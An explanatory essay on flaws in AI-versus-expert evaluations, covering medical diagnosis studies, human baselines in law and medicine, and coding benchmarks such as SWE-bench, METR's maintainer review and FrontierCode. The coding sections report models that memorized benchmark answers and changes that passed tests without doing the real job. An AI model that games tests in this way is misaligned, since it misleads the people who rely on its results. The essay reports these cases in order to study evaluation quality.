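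The 2026 test shows that the problem did not end with GPT-4. Its larger losses don't mean that newer models are worse at interviewing, because its cases were more complex and it counted a partly correct diagnosis, such as the right kind of disease without the exact subtype, as correct. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* also reports lower accuracy in conversation, on questions from neurosurgery board exams.

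A model can lose points in a conversation because it never obtains a fact, or because it obtains the fact but fails to use it. Both research teams tried to separate these causes. Johri and colleagues rewrote GPT-4's conversations as tidy paragraphs, and its multiple-choice score rose from 62.7% to 66.9%. Having the facts scattered through a conversation therefore explains about 4 of the 19 lost points. GPT-4 probably lost most of the rest because it never obtained some facts, or obtained them only in a patient's vague words.

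Ravenda and colleagues gave every model the transcripts of GLM 5.3 Flash, the most accurate model in conversation, and asked for a diagnosis. Llama 4 Scout's score doubled to 48.0%. GPT-6 Luna's rose to 56.3%, slightly above GLM's own 54.4%, so Luna's questions had limited its score more than its reasoning had. Luna had already used nearly all of its 50 turns, so asking more questions was not enough. Even with GLM's transcripts, Luna scored 27.6 points lower than it did on whole cases, so GLM's questions had also missed a lot of the information.

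These tests may exaggerate the loss. The simulated patients in the 2026 test answered only what the model asked, while real patients often volunteer information. The whole-case version also included every test result, and a biopsy report can come close to stating the diagnosis. Most importantly, no doctors took either test. Doctors who had to interview the same simulated patient would presumably lose points too, and nobody knows whether they would lose fewer. The results are evidence against using a whole-case score to predict how well a model would run a consultation, but not evidence that doctors would run it better. Microsoft's 83% came from a simulated question-and-answer test, so its system did have to ask for information.

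According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Hager and colleagues also tested models from 2024 or earlier on 2,400 cases drawn from real hospital records, in a simulation where information arrived bit by bit. The models were weak at diagnosis, at following guidelines and at interpreting laboratory results. They were also sensitive to the amount and order of information, which a vignette's writer decides in advance. The better result for o1 in Boston may be due to a newer generation of model, or to an easier task, since o1 did not have to choose any tests.

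### Changing the exam question

Multiple-choice questions reveal even more than vignettes do, because the correct answer is among the options. When Johri and colleagues removed the options but left the cases whole, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 48.6%. Part of that drop comes from losing lucky guesses, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. *From Small to Large* (2026) finds the same pattern in twelve current models. The strongest beat the human-expert baseline on two medical benchmarks when given options, but did much worse on the same questions without options.

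*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that Handler describes, in which "none of the other answers" replaced the correct option. A clinician checked 100 altered questions and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68. Six models then answered both versions of those 68 questions. Two were reasoning models: accuracy fell from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, and from 96% to 79% for OpenAI's o3-mini. It fell from 81% to 43% for Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, and by between 26 and 37 points for the other three.

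Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would have kept its score, because the medicine had not changed. This goes a little too far, because the altered question is harder for anyone. The original only requires recognizing the best option, while the altered one requires enough confidence to reject every option on offer. No people took the altered test, so it's unclear how much of the drop is peculiar to AI. Still, a patient's chart doesn't come with four options, one of them guaranteed to be right, so a model that needs the right answer in front of it will be less useful than its exam score suggests. *CLEAR* (2026) applies a similar test to 17 models and uses the term "humility deficit" for the difference between how often a model picks the right answer when it is there and how often it picks "None of the Above" when it isn't.

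Real charts also contain false statements, such as an earlier doctor's mistaken diagnosis, and a vignette's author usually removes them. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) reports that adding misleading context to exam questions lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0% across a group of models that included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

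### Scores early and late in a case

Vignettes usually test the final diagnosis, made once all the facts are available. Doctors start with a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain what they know so far. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on both, using 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, and revealing each case in steps. The models ranged from the Gemini 1.5 generation to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4.

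Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, announced that all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the pertinent information. On differential diagnosis, the paper reports failure rates that often exceeded 80%. The contrast is smaller than it looks because the two numbers are scored differently. A model "failed" a question unless it named every correct option and no incorrect one, and by that rule it also failed up to 40% of the final-diagnosis questions, according to a commentary by Peter Attia MD. The commentary puts ordinary accuracy on differential diagnosis at around 75%, which is compatible with a failure rate above 80%. If a question has six options and a model judges each one correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all six right only 18% of the time.

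Rao and colleagues made the comparison fairer by adjusting for some questions being harder than others, and found that accuracy was about 21 points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis. They conclude that models settle on one answer too early, where a doctor would keep several possibilities open. However, their test was not fully open-ended, because graders matched each free-text answer to a fixed set of options. The researchers also left the models' optional reasoning settings off, which may have lowered the scores.

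The emergency records are consistent with this, since o1 scored lowest at triage. Its lead over the two physicians was largest there because, although everyone finds a case harder with fewer facts, the physicians' scores fell more than o1's. Rao and colleagues had no human comparison, so their study can't establish that doctors are better than AI in the early stages.

### Whether the model has seen the case before

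A model may score higher on a case because it has memorized the answer. This risk is high for cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which prints the diagnosis with each case, and for widely copied exam questions. The MSD Manual's vignettes are also public.

The usual check for memorization is to compare the model's results on cases published before its training data ends with its results on cases published afterward. If the model does much worse on the later cases, memory probably helped with the earlier ones. o1-preview's training data ends in October 2023. Brodeur and colleagues found that the model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 79.8% of cases from before the cutoff and 73.5% of cases from after it, a difference that was not significant.

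This is only moderately reassuring. The percentages come from 87 of 109 earlier cases and 25 of 34 later ones, so by the usual approximation the 95% interval for the 6-point difference runs from about −10 to +23 points. The result is compatible with memory not helping at all or helping quite a lot. The later score is still the safer estimate of how o1-preview does on unfamiliar cases of this kind, and 73.5% is a high score.

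Other checks don't depend on dates:

- Researchers can use cases that have never been public. The six unpublished cases in the *Science* paper come from a set that researchers kept secret for this reason, and o1-preview's median score on them was 97%. Private hospital records serve the same purpose.
- They can hide an exam question, show the model only the answer choices and ask it to reconstruct the question. *From Small to Large* then compares each model's results on questions it could and could not rebuild.
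- They can search a model's output for memorized text. Johri and colleagues found no sign that GPT-4 had memorized their 2,000 cases. But while the method rarely raises a false alarm, nobody knows how often it misses a memorized case.

Memorization may also distort the comparison between whole cases and conversations. The cases that Ravenda and colleagues used go back to 1992, so models may have seen many of them in training. A model is more likely to recognize a case from its full text than from one sentence, when it has to ask for the rest. Some of the drop in scores in conversation could therefore be due to memorization raising the whole-case scores. The researchers suggest that comparing older and newer cases could measure this effect.

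### What a written case hides from doctors

Vignettes can also make doctors look worse than they are. A doctor who meets the man with chest pain can see whether he is pale, sweating or struggling to breathe, press on his chest, and ask one more question when an answer sounds odd. Someone reading about him can do none of this. Brodeur and colleagues tested text alone, and they note that clinicians also routinely use medical images and the patient's level of distress. A clinician in a JMIR report on the study likewise attributes doctors' judgment partly to years of "observing subtle signs" in patients.

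This matters most for the triage scores. The physicians who scored 50% and 55% were reading a nurse's notes about a patient they had never met. The record contains the least information at triage, so seeing the patient might help most then. Triage is also where o1 had its largest lead over the better physician, and some of that lead may exist because the physicians lacked information that doctors depend on.

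Nobody has measured how much seeing the patient, rather than only the written record, affects doctors' diagnoses. Researchers could do so by asking emergency doctors to write down five possible diagnoses while they are with the patient, then having the same graders score those lists alongside those from the AI and from doctors who saw only the record. The bedside doctors might not do better, because they would have less time and more interruptions than someone reading a file, and a patient's appearance can mislead.

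The handicap also depends on the job. Some doctors give second opinions from records alone, and a text-only comparison is fair for that work.

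## Which experts, working under which conditions

Headline comparisons usually label the human side "physicians" or "lawyers", but the human score comes from a particular group working under rules the researchers chose. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's AI led doctors by 47 points when the doctors could use reference sources and by 61 points when they could not.

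Researchers also decide which specialty to recruit from, how much experience to require, how much time to allow, whether participants work alone, and how to combine their results into one number.

### Who is in the group

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber et al., 2026) compared an AI system called MIRA with ten physicians in a simulated emergency department built from real hospital records. On 311 cases, MIRA's diagnosis was right 87.8% of the time and the physicians' 78.1%. The physicians worked under the same conditions as the AI, with the same tools and information.

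The ten physicians were a mixed group, however. Four were board-certified, with 7 to 11 years in practice. The other six were a radiologist, a haemato-oncologist (a specialist in blood diseases and cancer) and four residents (doctors still in specialist training), one of whom had only just passed the licensing exam. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine* that tabulates such studies, lists their fields as internal medicine, radiology and haemato-oncology, so apparently none was an emergency physician.

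A mixed group can be a reasonable comparison group, since residents treat many patients in real emergency departments. But 78.1% describes this particular mix, so a hospital staffed mainly by senior emergency physicians can't tell from it whether MIRA would beat its doctors. Separate scores for each level of experience would be more useful.

Small groups of experts also give imprecise baselines. The benchmark *AgentClinic* tested 11 older language models and three physicians on simulated consultations. The physicians scored 54%, plus or minus 28.5 points, while the best model, Claude 3.5, scored 62.1%, plus or minus 3.3 points. The physicians' range of 25.5% to 82.5% includes the scores of eight of the 11 models, so the comparison shows little more than that the physicians did better than the three lowest-scoring models.

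### Average, median or best

Suppose five doctors and an AI system take the same test. The doctors score 40%, 68%, 70%, 72% and 75%, and the AI scores 67%.

| Human baseline | Score | The AI, at 67% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 65% | 2 points ahead |
| Median | 70% | 3 points behind |
| Best doctor | 75% | 8 points behind |

An AI can outscore the average of five doctors even when four of them beat it, because one weak score can pull the mean down. A press release could then truthfully say that the AI beat the average doctor. The doctor with the weak score may be bad at the job, or may have hurried through an unpaid test at the end of the week.

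The right baseline depends on the decision. If patients see whichever doctor is free, the mean score estimates how often they would get a correct answer. The median describes a typical doctor. The best score matters for claims that an AI can do what no human expert can.

The best score is also partly due to luck. If five equally skilled doctors are each right 60% of the time in the long run, the highest of their scores on 50 cases will be about 68% on average. A larger group will produce a higher best score even if its members are no better.

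*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used a strict human baseline. It tested how well AI models and human experts design experiments in AI research, using eight tasks. In each task, the person or model described experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran all the code. The 24 experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field before they began. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best of their attempts counted.

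The researchers measured how much computing time each side needed to reach the same result. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the human baseline, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The whole interval is above 1, so the model beat a demanding baseline. Fable 5.1 was 1.68 times as efficient on the seven tasks it attempted, but with an interval of 0.76 to 3.81, it could have been better or worse than the experts. Both models would have looked stronger if the researchers had compared them with the average expert.

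With 24 experts spread over eight tasks, the "best" expert on each task is the best of about three people, a much weaker standard than the best in the field. The experts also had to design and interpret their experiments without AI help, which may no longer be how such people work.

Taking the best attempt on every task is stricter than picking the best person, because different experts may have done best on different tasks. For a similar reason, a team can know far more than any of its members, so a low average for individuals doesn't imply a low score for the team. If five doctors each solve 20% of a set of puzzle cases, and their successes are independent, they will have at least one correct answer among them for about 67% of the cases (1 − 0.8⁵). In reality, doctors tend to get stuck on the same cases, so the share would be lower, and the group would still have to recognize which member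 was right.

### How Microsoft's diagnostic test works

Microsoft's comparison deserves a close look because the gap it reported between AI and experts is so large and because the company published unusually full details of an early version. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 consecutive cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025 into interactive puzzles.

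1. The doctor or AI reads a summary of two or three sentences. One begins with a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding near a tonsil, which antibiotics had not helped.
2. The doctor or AI then asks questions, orders tests, or commits to a diagnosis. Only one diagnosis is allowed per case.
3. A language model called the Gatekeeper, which has the full case file, answers each request. It gives out a finding only in response to a specific question or test, and refuses vague requests.
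4. A second language model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning that treatment would stay largely the same.
5. The program adds up an estimated cost, with $300 for each visit to a doctor plus the price of every test at a large US health system.

The published articles don't contain the result of every test that someone might order. When a result was missing, the Gatekeeper at first replied that it was not available, but people could tell from this that they were on the wrong track. Nori and colleagues therefore had the Gatekeeper invent a plausible result that fitted the rest of the case.

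The Gatekeeper and the Judge both seem to have worked as intended. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, and concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis. In-house physicians also graded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the Judge on five, four of which they thought it had graded too harshly.

The AI system, MAI-DxO, is a set of instructions that makes one language model act as a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful spending, and one checks the others' work. In MAI-DxO's most accurate setting, several panels work on the case separately and another panel picks the final answer.

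The test compares a simulated team with a doctor working alone. This apparent unfairness explains little of the gap, because the underlying model, OpenAI's o3, scored 78.6% without any panel.

### The doctors in the 2025 version

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care physicians and four were hospital generalists. They questioned the same Gatekeeper as the AI by text chat, but could not use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, and they averaged 19.9%.

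| | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The best single physician scored 41%. If all 21 physicians were equally skilled and had about 36 cases each, the best would still score about 33% by chance, so part of that 41% is probably luck. GPT-4o alone scored higher than 41%, so comparing it with the best physician instead of the average doesn't change the conclusion here.

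Microsoft's 85.5% accuracy and its lower costs than physicians came from different versions of its system. The version that scored 85.5% cost about 2.4 times as much per case as the physicians did. Another version cost about a fifth less than the physicians and scored 79.9%, which is still four times their average.

The physicians also saw only the newest 56 cases, while the AI results in the table cover all 304. This mismatch would normally be a serious flaw, but the AI systems tended to do slightly better on the 56 than on the full set, so it probably didn't create their lead. Most of the 56 also appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorization is an unlikely explanation.

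Time and motivation are harder to judge. Nori and colleagues set no time limit but asked the physicians to complete as many cases as possible during the study. The physicians averaged 11.8 minutes per case, although the cases are long and unusual. A doctor with the same patient on a ward would think about the problem for days as test results came in, and would probably ask someone for advice.

The choice of generalists matters most. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, the company's announcement of the result, acknowledges that such cases often require several specialists. A family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer is supposed to refer the patient to a cancer specialist, but the test didn't allow referrals. The doctors' score of 19.9% therefore reflects work that they aren't expected to do alone in practice.

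Nori and colleagues make a similar point, calling it unrealistic to expect one doctor to master all these cases and asking whether researchers should compare AI with individual physicians or with hospital-like teams. They describe the physicians' score as a first-order approximation and write that their results do not establish how well the system would work in practice. They also could not measure false alarms, because the set included no healthy patients. Some coverage left out these cautions. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, describe how the study became the basis for bold claims that the technology was better than human doctors.

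### The 2026 version

The version published in *Science* in October 2026 let physicians use references, which answered one of the main objections. Physicians with references scored 36%, compared with 22% without them. This closed a little under a quarter of the gap with MAI-DxO, so the ban on references accounted for only part of the AI's lead.

The new version also added more typical cases from emergency departments. MAI-DxO scored 80% on these and the physicians 47%. The AI did about as well as it had on the journal cases, while the physicians did better than they had, as one would expect with cases closer to their ordinary work. This result is better evidence about everyday diagnosis than the 83%, though it still comes from a simulation.

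Lapid (2026) reports in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* that the researchers also found the AI's investigations cost less than human doctors' did. As with the preprint, readers need to know which setting produced each figure. According to EconoTimes, a version tuned for cost scored 81% on the journal cases, slightly below the headline 83%.

Neither version included specialists or teams. The remaining 47-point gap on the journal cases could therefore reflect the AI's ability, the physicians' lack of specialist training, or both. Researchers could separate the two by giving each case to a specialist in the relevant field, or by letting a generalist choose which specialists to consult. The second design is better because choosing the right specialist in advance would reveal part of the answer.

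Doctors did better in another study that used cases from the same journal. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists a 2025 experiment with 302 cases, in which 20 internal medicine physicians had the correct diagnosis among their top ten in 44.4% of cases, and Google's AI system did in 59.1%. These physicians read the whole case and could name ten diagnoses instead of one, so their 44.4% isn't directly comparable to the 36%. But the AI's lead was about 15 points here rather than 47, which gives a very different impression of how far doctors are behind.

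Microsoft plans its next study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. Lapid describes the task as triage in the emergency waiting room. If the physicians assess the patients in person, they will have their usual information, which would make them a much better basis for comparison at that hospital.

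### In defense of closed-book generalists

Nori and colleagues had good reasons to ban physicians from using references in their first version. The journal's cases are online, so a physician who searched for the main symptoms might have found the published answer. Some search engines also show AI-written summaries, so the score of a physician who used one would have partly measured another AI system.

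A closed-book test also isolates the doctor's own skill, which matters because references only help people who know what to look up. A doctor who never considers that a patient in hospital might have drunk hand sanitizer will not search for it. (One of the journal cases turned on exactly that. MAI-DxO asked about it early and solved the case for an estimated $795, while o3 alone ordered a brain scan and got it wrong.)

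A separate reason to choose generalists is that many patients see no one else. The nearest specialist is hours away or has a long waiting list. Nori and colleagues say the system might most benefit clinicians in remote and poorly resourced places. For patients there, the practical question is whether the AI would do better than the doctor they can actually see, not whether it would do better than the world's best specialist.

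These arguments support testing generalists more than they support banning references. A doctor in a remote clinic usually has a phone and some textbooks, so the score with references is more relevant to that clinic. The ban also affects the two sides unequally, because a language model can still draw on the large part of the medical literature it absorbed in training, while doctors have only what they remember. One compromise would be to give doctors an offline library of material published before the first test case appeared, so that they could look up diseases but not the answers.

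### Google's AMIE and the chat window

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a conversational system that questions patients by text. In three studies, researchers compared it with primary care physicians, using actors as patients. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports the results.

| Study | Physicians | Measure | Physicians' score | AMIE's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
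| Diagnostic consultations in 159 scenarios (2025) | 20 | Correct diagnosis ranked first | 66% | 78% |
| The same consultations | 20 | Correct diagnosis in the top three | 76% | 90% |
| Consultations with skin photographs, heart tracings and documents (2026) | 19 | Correct diagnosis in the top three | 68% | 80% |
| Treatment over several visits in 100 scenarios (2026) | 21 | Appropriate plan at the first visit | 72% | 95% |

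The physicians in these consultations had to get the facts from a patient rather than read them in a written case. They did this through live text chat, which was unfamiliar to them, according to the comment in *Nature Medicine*. People type more slowly than they speak, so a doctor may ask fewer questions or explain less, while a language model can write a long, polite paragraph in seconds.

In the first study, neither the actors nor the graders were supposed to know who was a doctor and who was an AI. Text chat makes this possible, whereas on video an actor would know at once. The design therefore keeps the actors' attitudes to AI from biasing the results, but it introduces a new bias because the doctors are uncomfortable with the medium.

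The handicap probably lowers the doctors' scores, but these results don't measure by how much. A study could measure the effect by having the same physicians see the same actors by chat and in person, then comparing their scores. Until someone does this, the AMIE results apply best to medical services that already work by text message. The natural comparison there would be with the doctors who do that job every day, because they would be practiced at consulting by text.

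The third study found its 23-point gap with physicians who also lacked the patient's chart, which they normally use. A doctor who plans treatment over several visits relies on old results and notes from colleagues.

### One bar exam score, four percentiles

Law has the clearest case of a comparison group changing a result, because the AI's score stayed the same. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test US law graduates take to become lawyers, with a score of 298 out of 400, around the top 10% of test takers.

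In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) examined the test takers behind GPT-4's reported 90th-percentile score. The percentile appeared to come from February results in Illinois. Most law graduates take the exam in July, and many of those who fail try again in February, so the February group includes a high share of people who have already failed. Martínez also estimated where GPT-4 would rank in other groups.

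| Group | GPT-4's percentile overall | On the essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test takers | About 90th | |
| July test takers | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time test takers | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

The last row comes closest to comparing GPT-4 with lawyers, since people who fail the exam can't practice. In that comparison, GPT-4 was about average overall and weak on the essays, which resemble legal work more than multiple-choice questions do.

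Some of these percentiles are estimates based on assumptions about how scores were distributed, so the exact numbers are less certain than the pattern. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and the table doesn't show what current models would score. GPT-4's passing score of 298 was the same in every comparison, and only the group it was compared with changed.

### Contract reviewers and legal researchers

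LawGeex, which sold contract-review software, ran an early contest between AI and practicing lawyers in 2018. Its software and 20 US-trained lawyers each looked for legal issues in five nondisclosure agreements, which are contracts to keep information secret. The software averaged 94% accuracy and the lawyers 85%. The lawyers took an average of 92 minutes and the software took 26 seconds.

The lawyers had experience with contracts, which made them a better comparison group than attorneys in general. Their individual scores ranged from 67% to 94%, and the highest matched the software's. A comparison with the best lawyer would have shown equal accuracy and an enormous difference in speed. That is arguably the more important finding, although the test covered only one simple kind of contract, and the company that ran it was selling the software.

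Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, has since run larger tests. Its first *Vals Legal AI Report*, in February 2025, compared commercial AI tools with lawyers from Cognia, a legal services company, on seven kinds of legal task. Four of the tasks show how much the result varied.

| Task | Lawyers | Best AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about documents | 70.1% | 94.8% |
| Summarizing documents | 50.3% | 77.2% |
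| Putting events in order of date | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Marking up changes to contracts | 79.7% | 65.0% |

The right-hand column shows the score of the best tool for each task, chosen after the results were in, while the left-hand column gives a single score for the lawyers. A law firm has to choose a tool beforehand and can't switch to the winner for every task. A fairer comparison would set the average tool against the average lawyer, or the best tool against the best lawyer.

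In October 2025, Vals published a second report, on legal research. Four AI products, including the general chatbot ChatGPT, scored between 74% and 78% overall, and lawyers who worked without generative AI scored 69%. The choice of lawyers could easily account for a few points of this modest gap, since a specialist in the relevant area of law would presumably know some answers that a generalist has to look up.

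Lawyers without AI were a natural baseline when few lawyers used it. As more lawyers use AI, the relevant comparison for many firms will be between a new tool and lawyers who already use an older one. The same applies to doctors.

### Standards for human baselines

*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 human baselines from evaluations of general AI models and finds widespread weaknesses in how researchers built and reported them. Its recommendations draw on methods from fields with long experience of measuring people, such as psychology and survey research.

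- Define the population. "Primary care physicians in Britain" is a population that a researcher can sample from, while "experts" is not.
- Recruit enough people to detect a difference of the size that matters, and choose them so that they represent that population.
- Give people and AI the same test items, with comparable instructions and tools, and explain any difference that remains.
- Train people on the interface, and pay them in a way that rewards effort.
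- Report the uncertainty in the human score as well as in the AI's, along with who took part and under what conditions.

They also provide a checklist for researchers to publish with their results. The checklist lets readers see what kind of comparison they have, though it can't make the comparison fair. Nori and colleagues reported their physicians' specialties, experience, tools and time per case, so critics could identify the weak points precisely. Many studies report much less.

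Equal conditions are also hard to define. In *TasteVal*, people and models had the same computing budget and number of hours, yet the best model's attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. Jaffe and Sherburn think equal spending could have improved the model's results substantially by paying for many more attempts. In medicine, equal time might mean giving a doctor the few minutes an AI needs, or giving the AI the days a hospital team would take. Researchers have to choose one resource to hold equal, and an employer comparing costs may choose differently from a patient who needs an answer quickly.

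## How answers are scored

Every score depends on a rule for what counts as correct. In a multiple-choice exam, the rule is a list of right answers, and a computer can apply it to thousands of papers at almost no cost. An employer's or client's requirements are usually harder to write down. A law firm that asks for a memo wants it to state the law correctly, answer the client's question and be short enough to read. Researchers with thousands of answers to grade tend to score only the part of the job that a computer can check.

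Programming illustrates what such a scoring rule leaves out, because programmers routinely check code in two ways. They run automated tests, small programs that feed the code known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Another programmer then reads the code and decides whether to accept it. The best-known coding benchmarks used only the tests.

### Inside a SWE-bench task

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks released in 2024, became a standard measure of AI coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the tasks work.

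1. Someone reported a problem, called an issue, in one of 12 open-source projects written in the programming language Python. In one case, a function in the mathematics library SymPy left out one of the solutions to an equation.
2. A programmer fixed the problem, and the project's maintainers, who decide which changes go in, accepted the fix.
3. Years later, an AI model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It gets neither the human solution nor the tests.
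4. The model writes a change to the code.
5. A computer applies the change and runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is gone. The second set passed before and should still pass, which guards against breaking something else.
6. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

The tasks come from real projects, and no grader's taste affects the result. But passing the tests is only part of what a maintainer looks for. The tests don't cover:

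- Readability. A convoluted fix may work today and cause trouble for the next person who has to change it.
- Documentation, which users need if the program now behaves differently.
- Fit with the project. The new code may duplicate a function that already exists, or ignore the conventions that everyone else follows.
- Side effects outside the tests, such as a slower program or a new security hole.

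### Tests that fail correct work

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified. For each of 1,699 candidate tasks, it had three engineers look for unfair tests and unclear descriptions, and it kept 500 of the tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to stop too.

This was partly because many tests still rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

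In 49 of the 82, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a programmer who solved the problem but chose another name would fail. In 26 more, the tests checked for things not specified in the description. In the SymPy task, for example, the original fix dealt with three issues and the tests cover all three, but the model receives the text of only one.

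If a model cannot pass those 82 tasks honestly, it can score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so the benchmark could measure almost no further progress.

OpenAI's other reason was that models had been trained on the answers. The 12 projects are public, and AI companies use public code for training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required an option called "edit_only", which the issue doesn't call for. The model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the option from the project's release notes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of another task and its solution when given only the task's ID. Every leading model OpenAI tested had memorized at least some of the material.

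Badly written tests lower scores and exposure to the answers raises them, but the two flaws don't cancel out. A badly written test may reject a solution that a model works out itself, but it will accept the original fix reproduced from memory. Exposure to the answers therefore raises scores most on the tasks with the worst tests.

Estimates of the share of flawed tasks differ. The 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the full set, but OpenAI audited only about a quarter of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated 5% to 10%. Its current page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, is labeled "Flawed".

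OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the tests were too strict, as before. Others checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass.

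### Whether maintainers would accept the code

METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, has compared passing the tests with passing review. In August 2025 its own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks, most of them large. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a bigger study, in which four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 issues. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to the code, and to merge it is to accept it.) The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

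Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed all the tests. METR estimated that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of these, even after correcting for inconsistency among reviewers.

The correction matters because maintainers disagree with one another. METR had maintainers review 47 of the original human solutions that the projects had accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR then divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. After this correction, the share of attempts that maintainers would merge was on average 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. Without it, the difference was 35 points.

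Five models each attempted 95 issues, and 265 of the 475 attempts (56%) passed the tests. Subtracting the uncorrected 35 percentage points leaves about 21% that maintainers would have merged as written.

The 68% is a rough figure because it comes from only 47 reviews. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 55% to 81%, and METR's own intervals don't include this uncertainty. But even if the true approval rate for human work were only 55%, the correction would raise the AI models' 21% to about 38%, still far below 56%, so the gap between tests and maintainers is real, though its size is uncertain.

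Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some objected to the quality of the code, such as its verbosity or its failure to follow the project's standards. Other changes broke unrelated code or did not properly solve the problem in the issue. These last two faults are more worrying because the changes had passed tests meant to catch them. Maintainers also rated how close each change was to being acceptable. The gap was about as large when METR counted anything above 80% of the way as a success, so the maintainers were not only objecting to small details.

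The study was not a fair contest between AI and people, and METR does not present it as one. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments from a reviewer and tries again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. But the models benefited because maintainers agreed to ignore missing tests, which they would normally demand. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rates don't describe the models programmers use now.

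### A benchmark built around the maintainer's decision

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to turn the maintainer's judgment into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan, et al., 2026) describes the first version. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. A solution must pass several kinds of checks.

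| Question | How the benchmark checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the change solve the problem? | Automated tests. On open-ended tasks, an AI first adapts the tests to the solution, so that a different function name doesn't cause a failure. |
| Does it leave existing features working and follow the project's formatting rules? | Automatic commands |
| Are the tests that the model wrote any good? | They must fail on the old, broken code. |
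| Does it stay within the task? | Limits on which files and how many lines may change, sometimes with an AI check |
| Is the code readable and in keeping with the project? | An AI reviews it against written instructions. |

The maintainer marks a criterion as a blocker if failing it would stop a merge. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Other solutions earn points for each criterion they meet.

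One task was to write a new function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of each multi-line warning and the old method for the rest. The program prints the same text either way, so the problem wouldn't show up in a test that checks only the output. But if someone later changes the new function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go there. The maintainer had marked this problem as a blocker.

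Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. If an issue describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in similar code nearby, the model should find and fix both.

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
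| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
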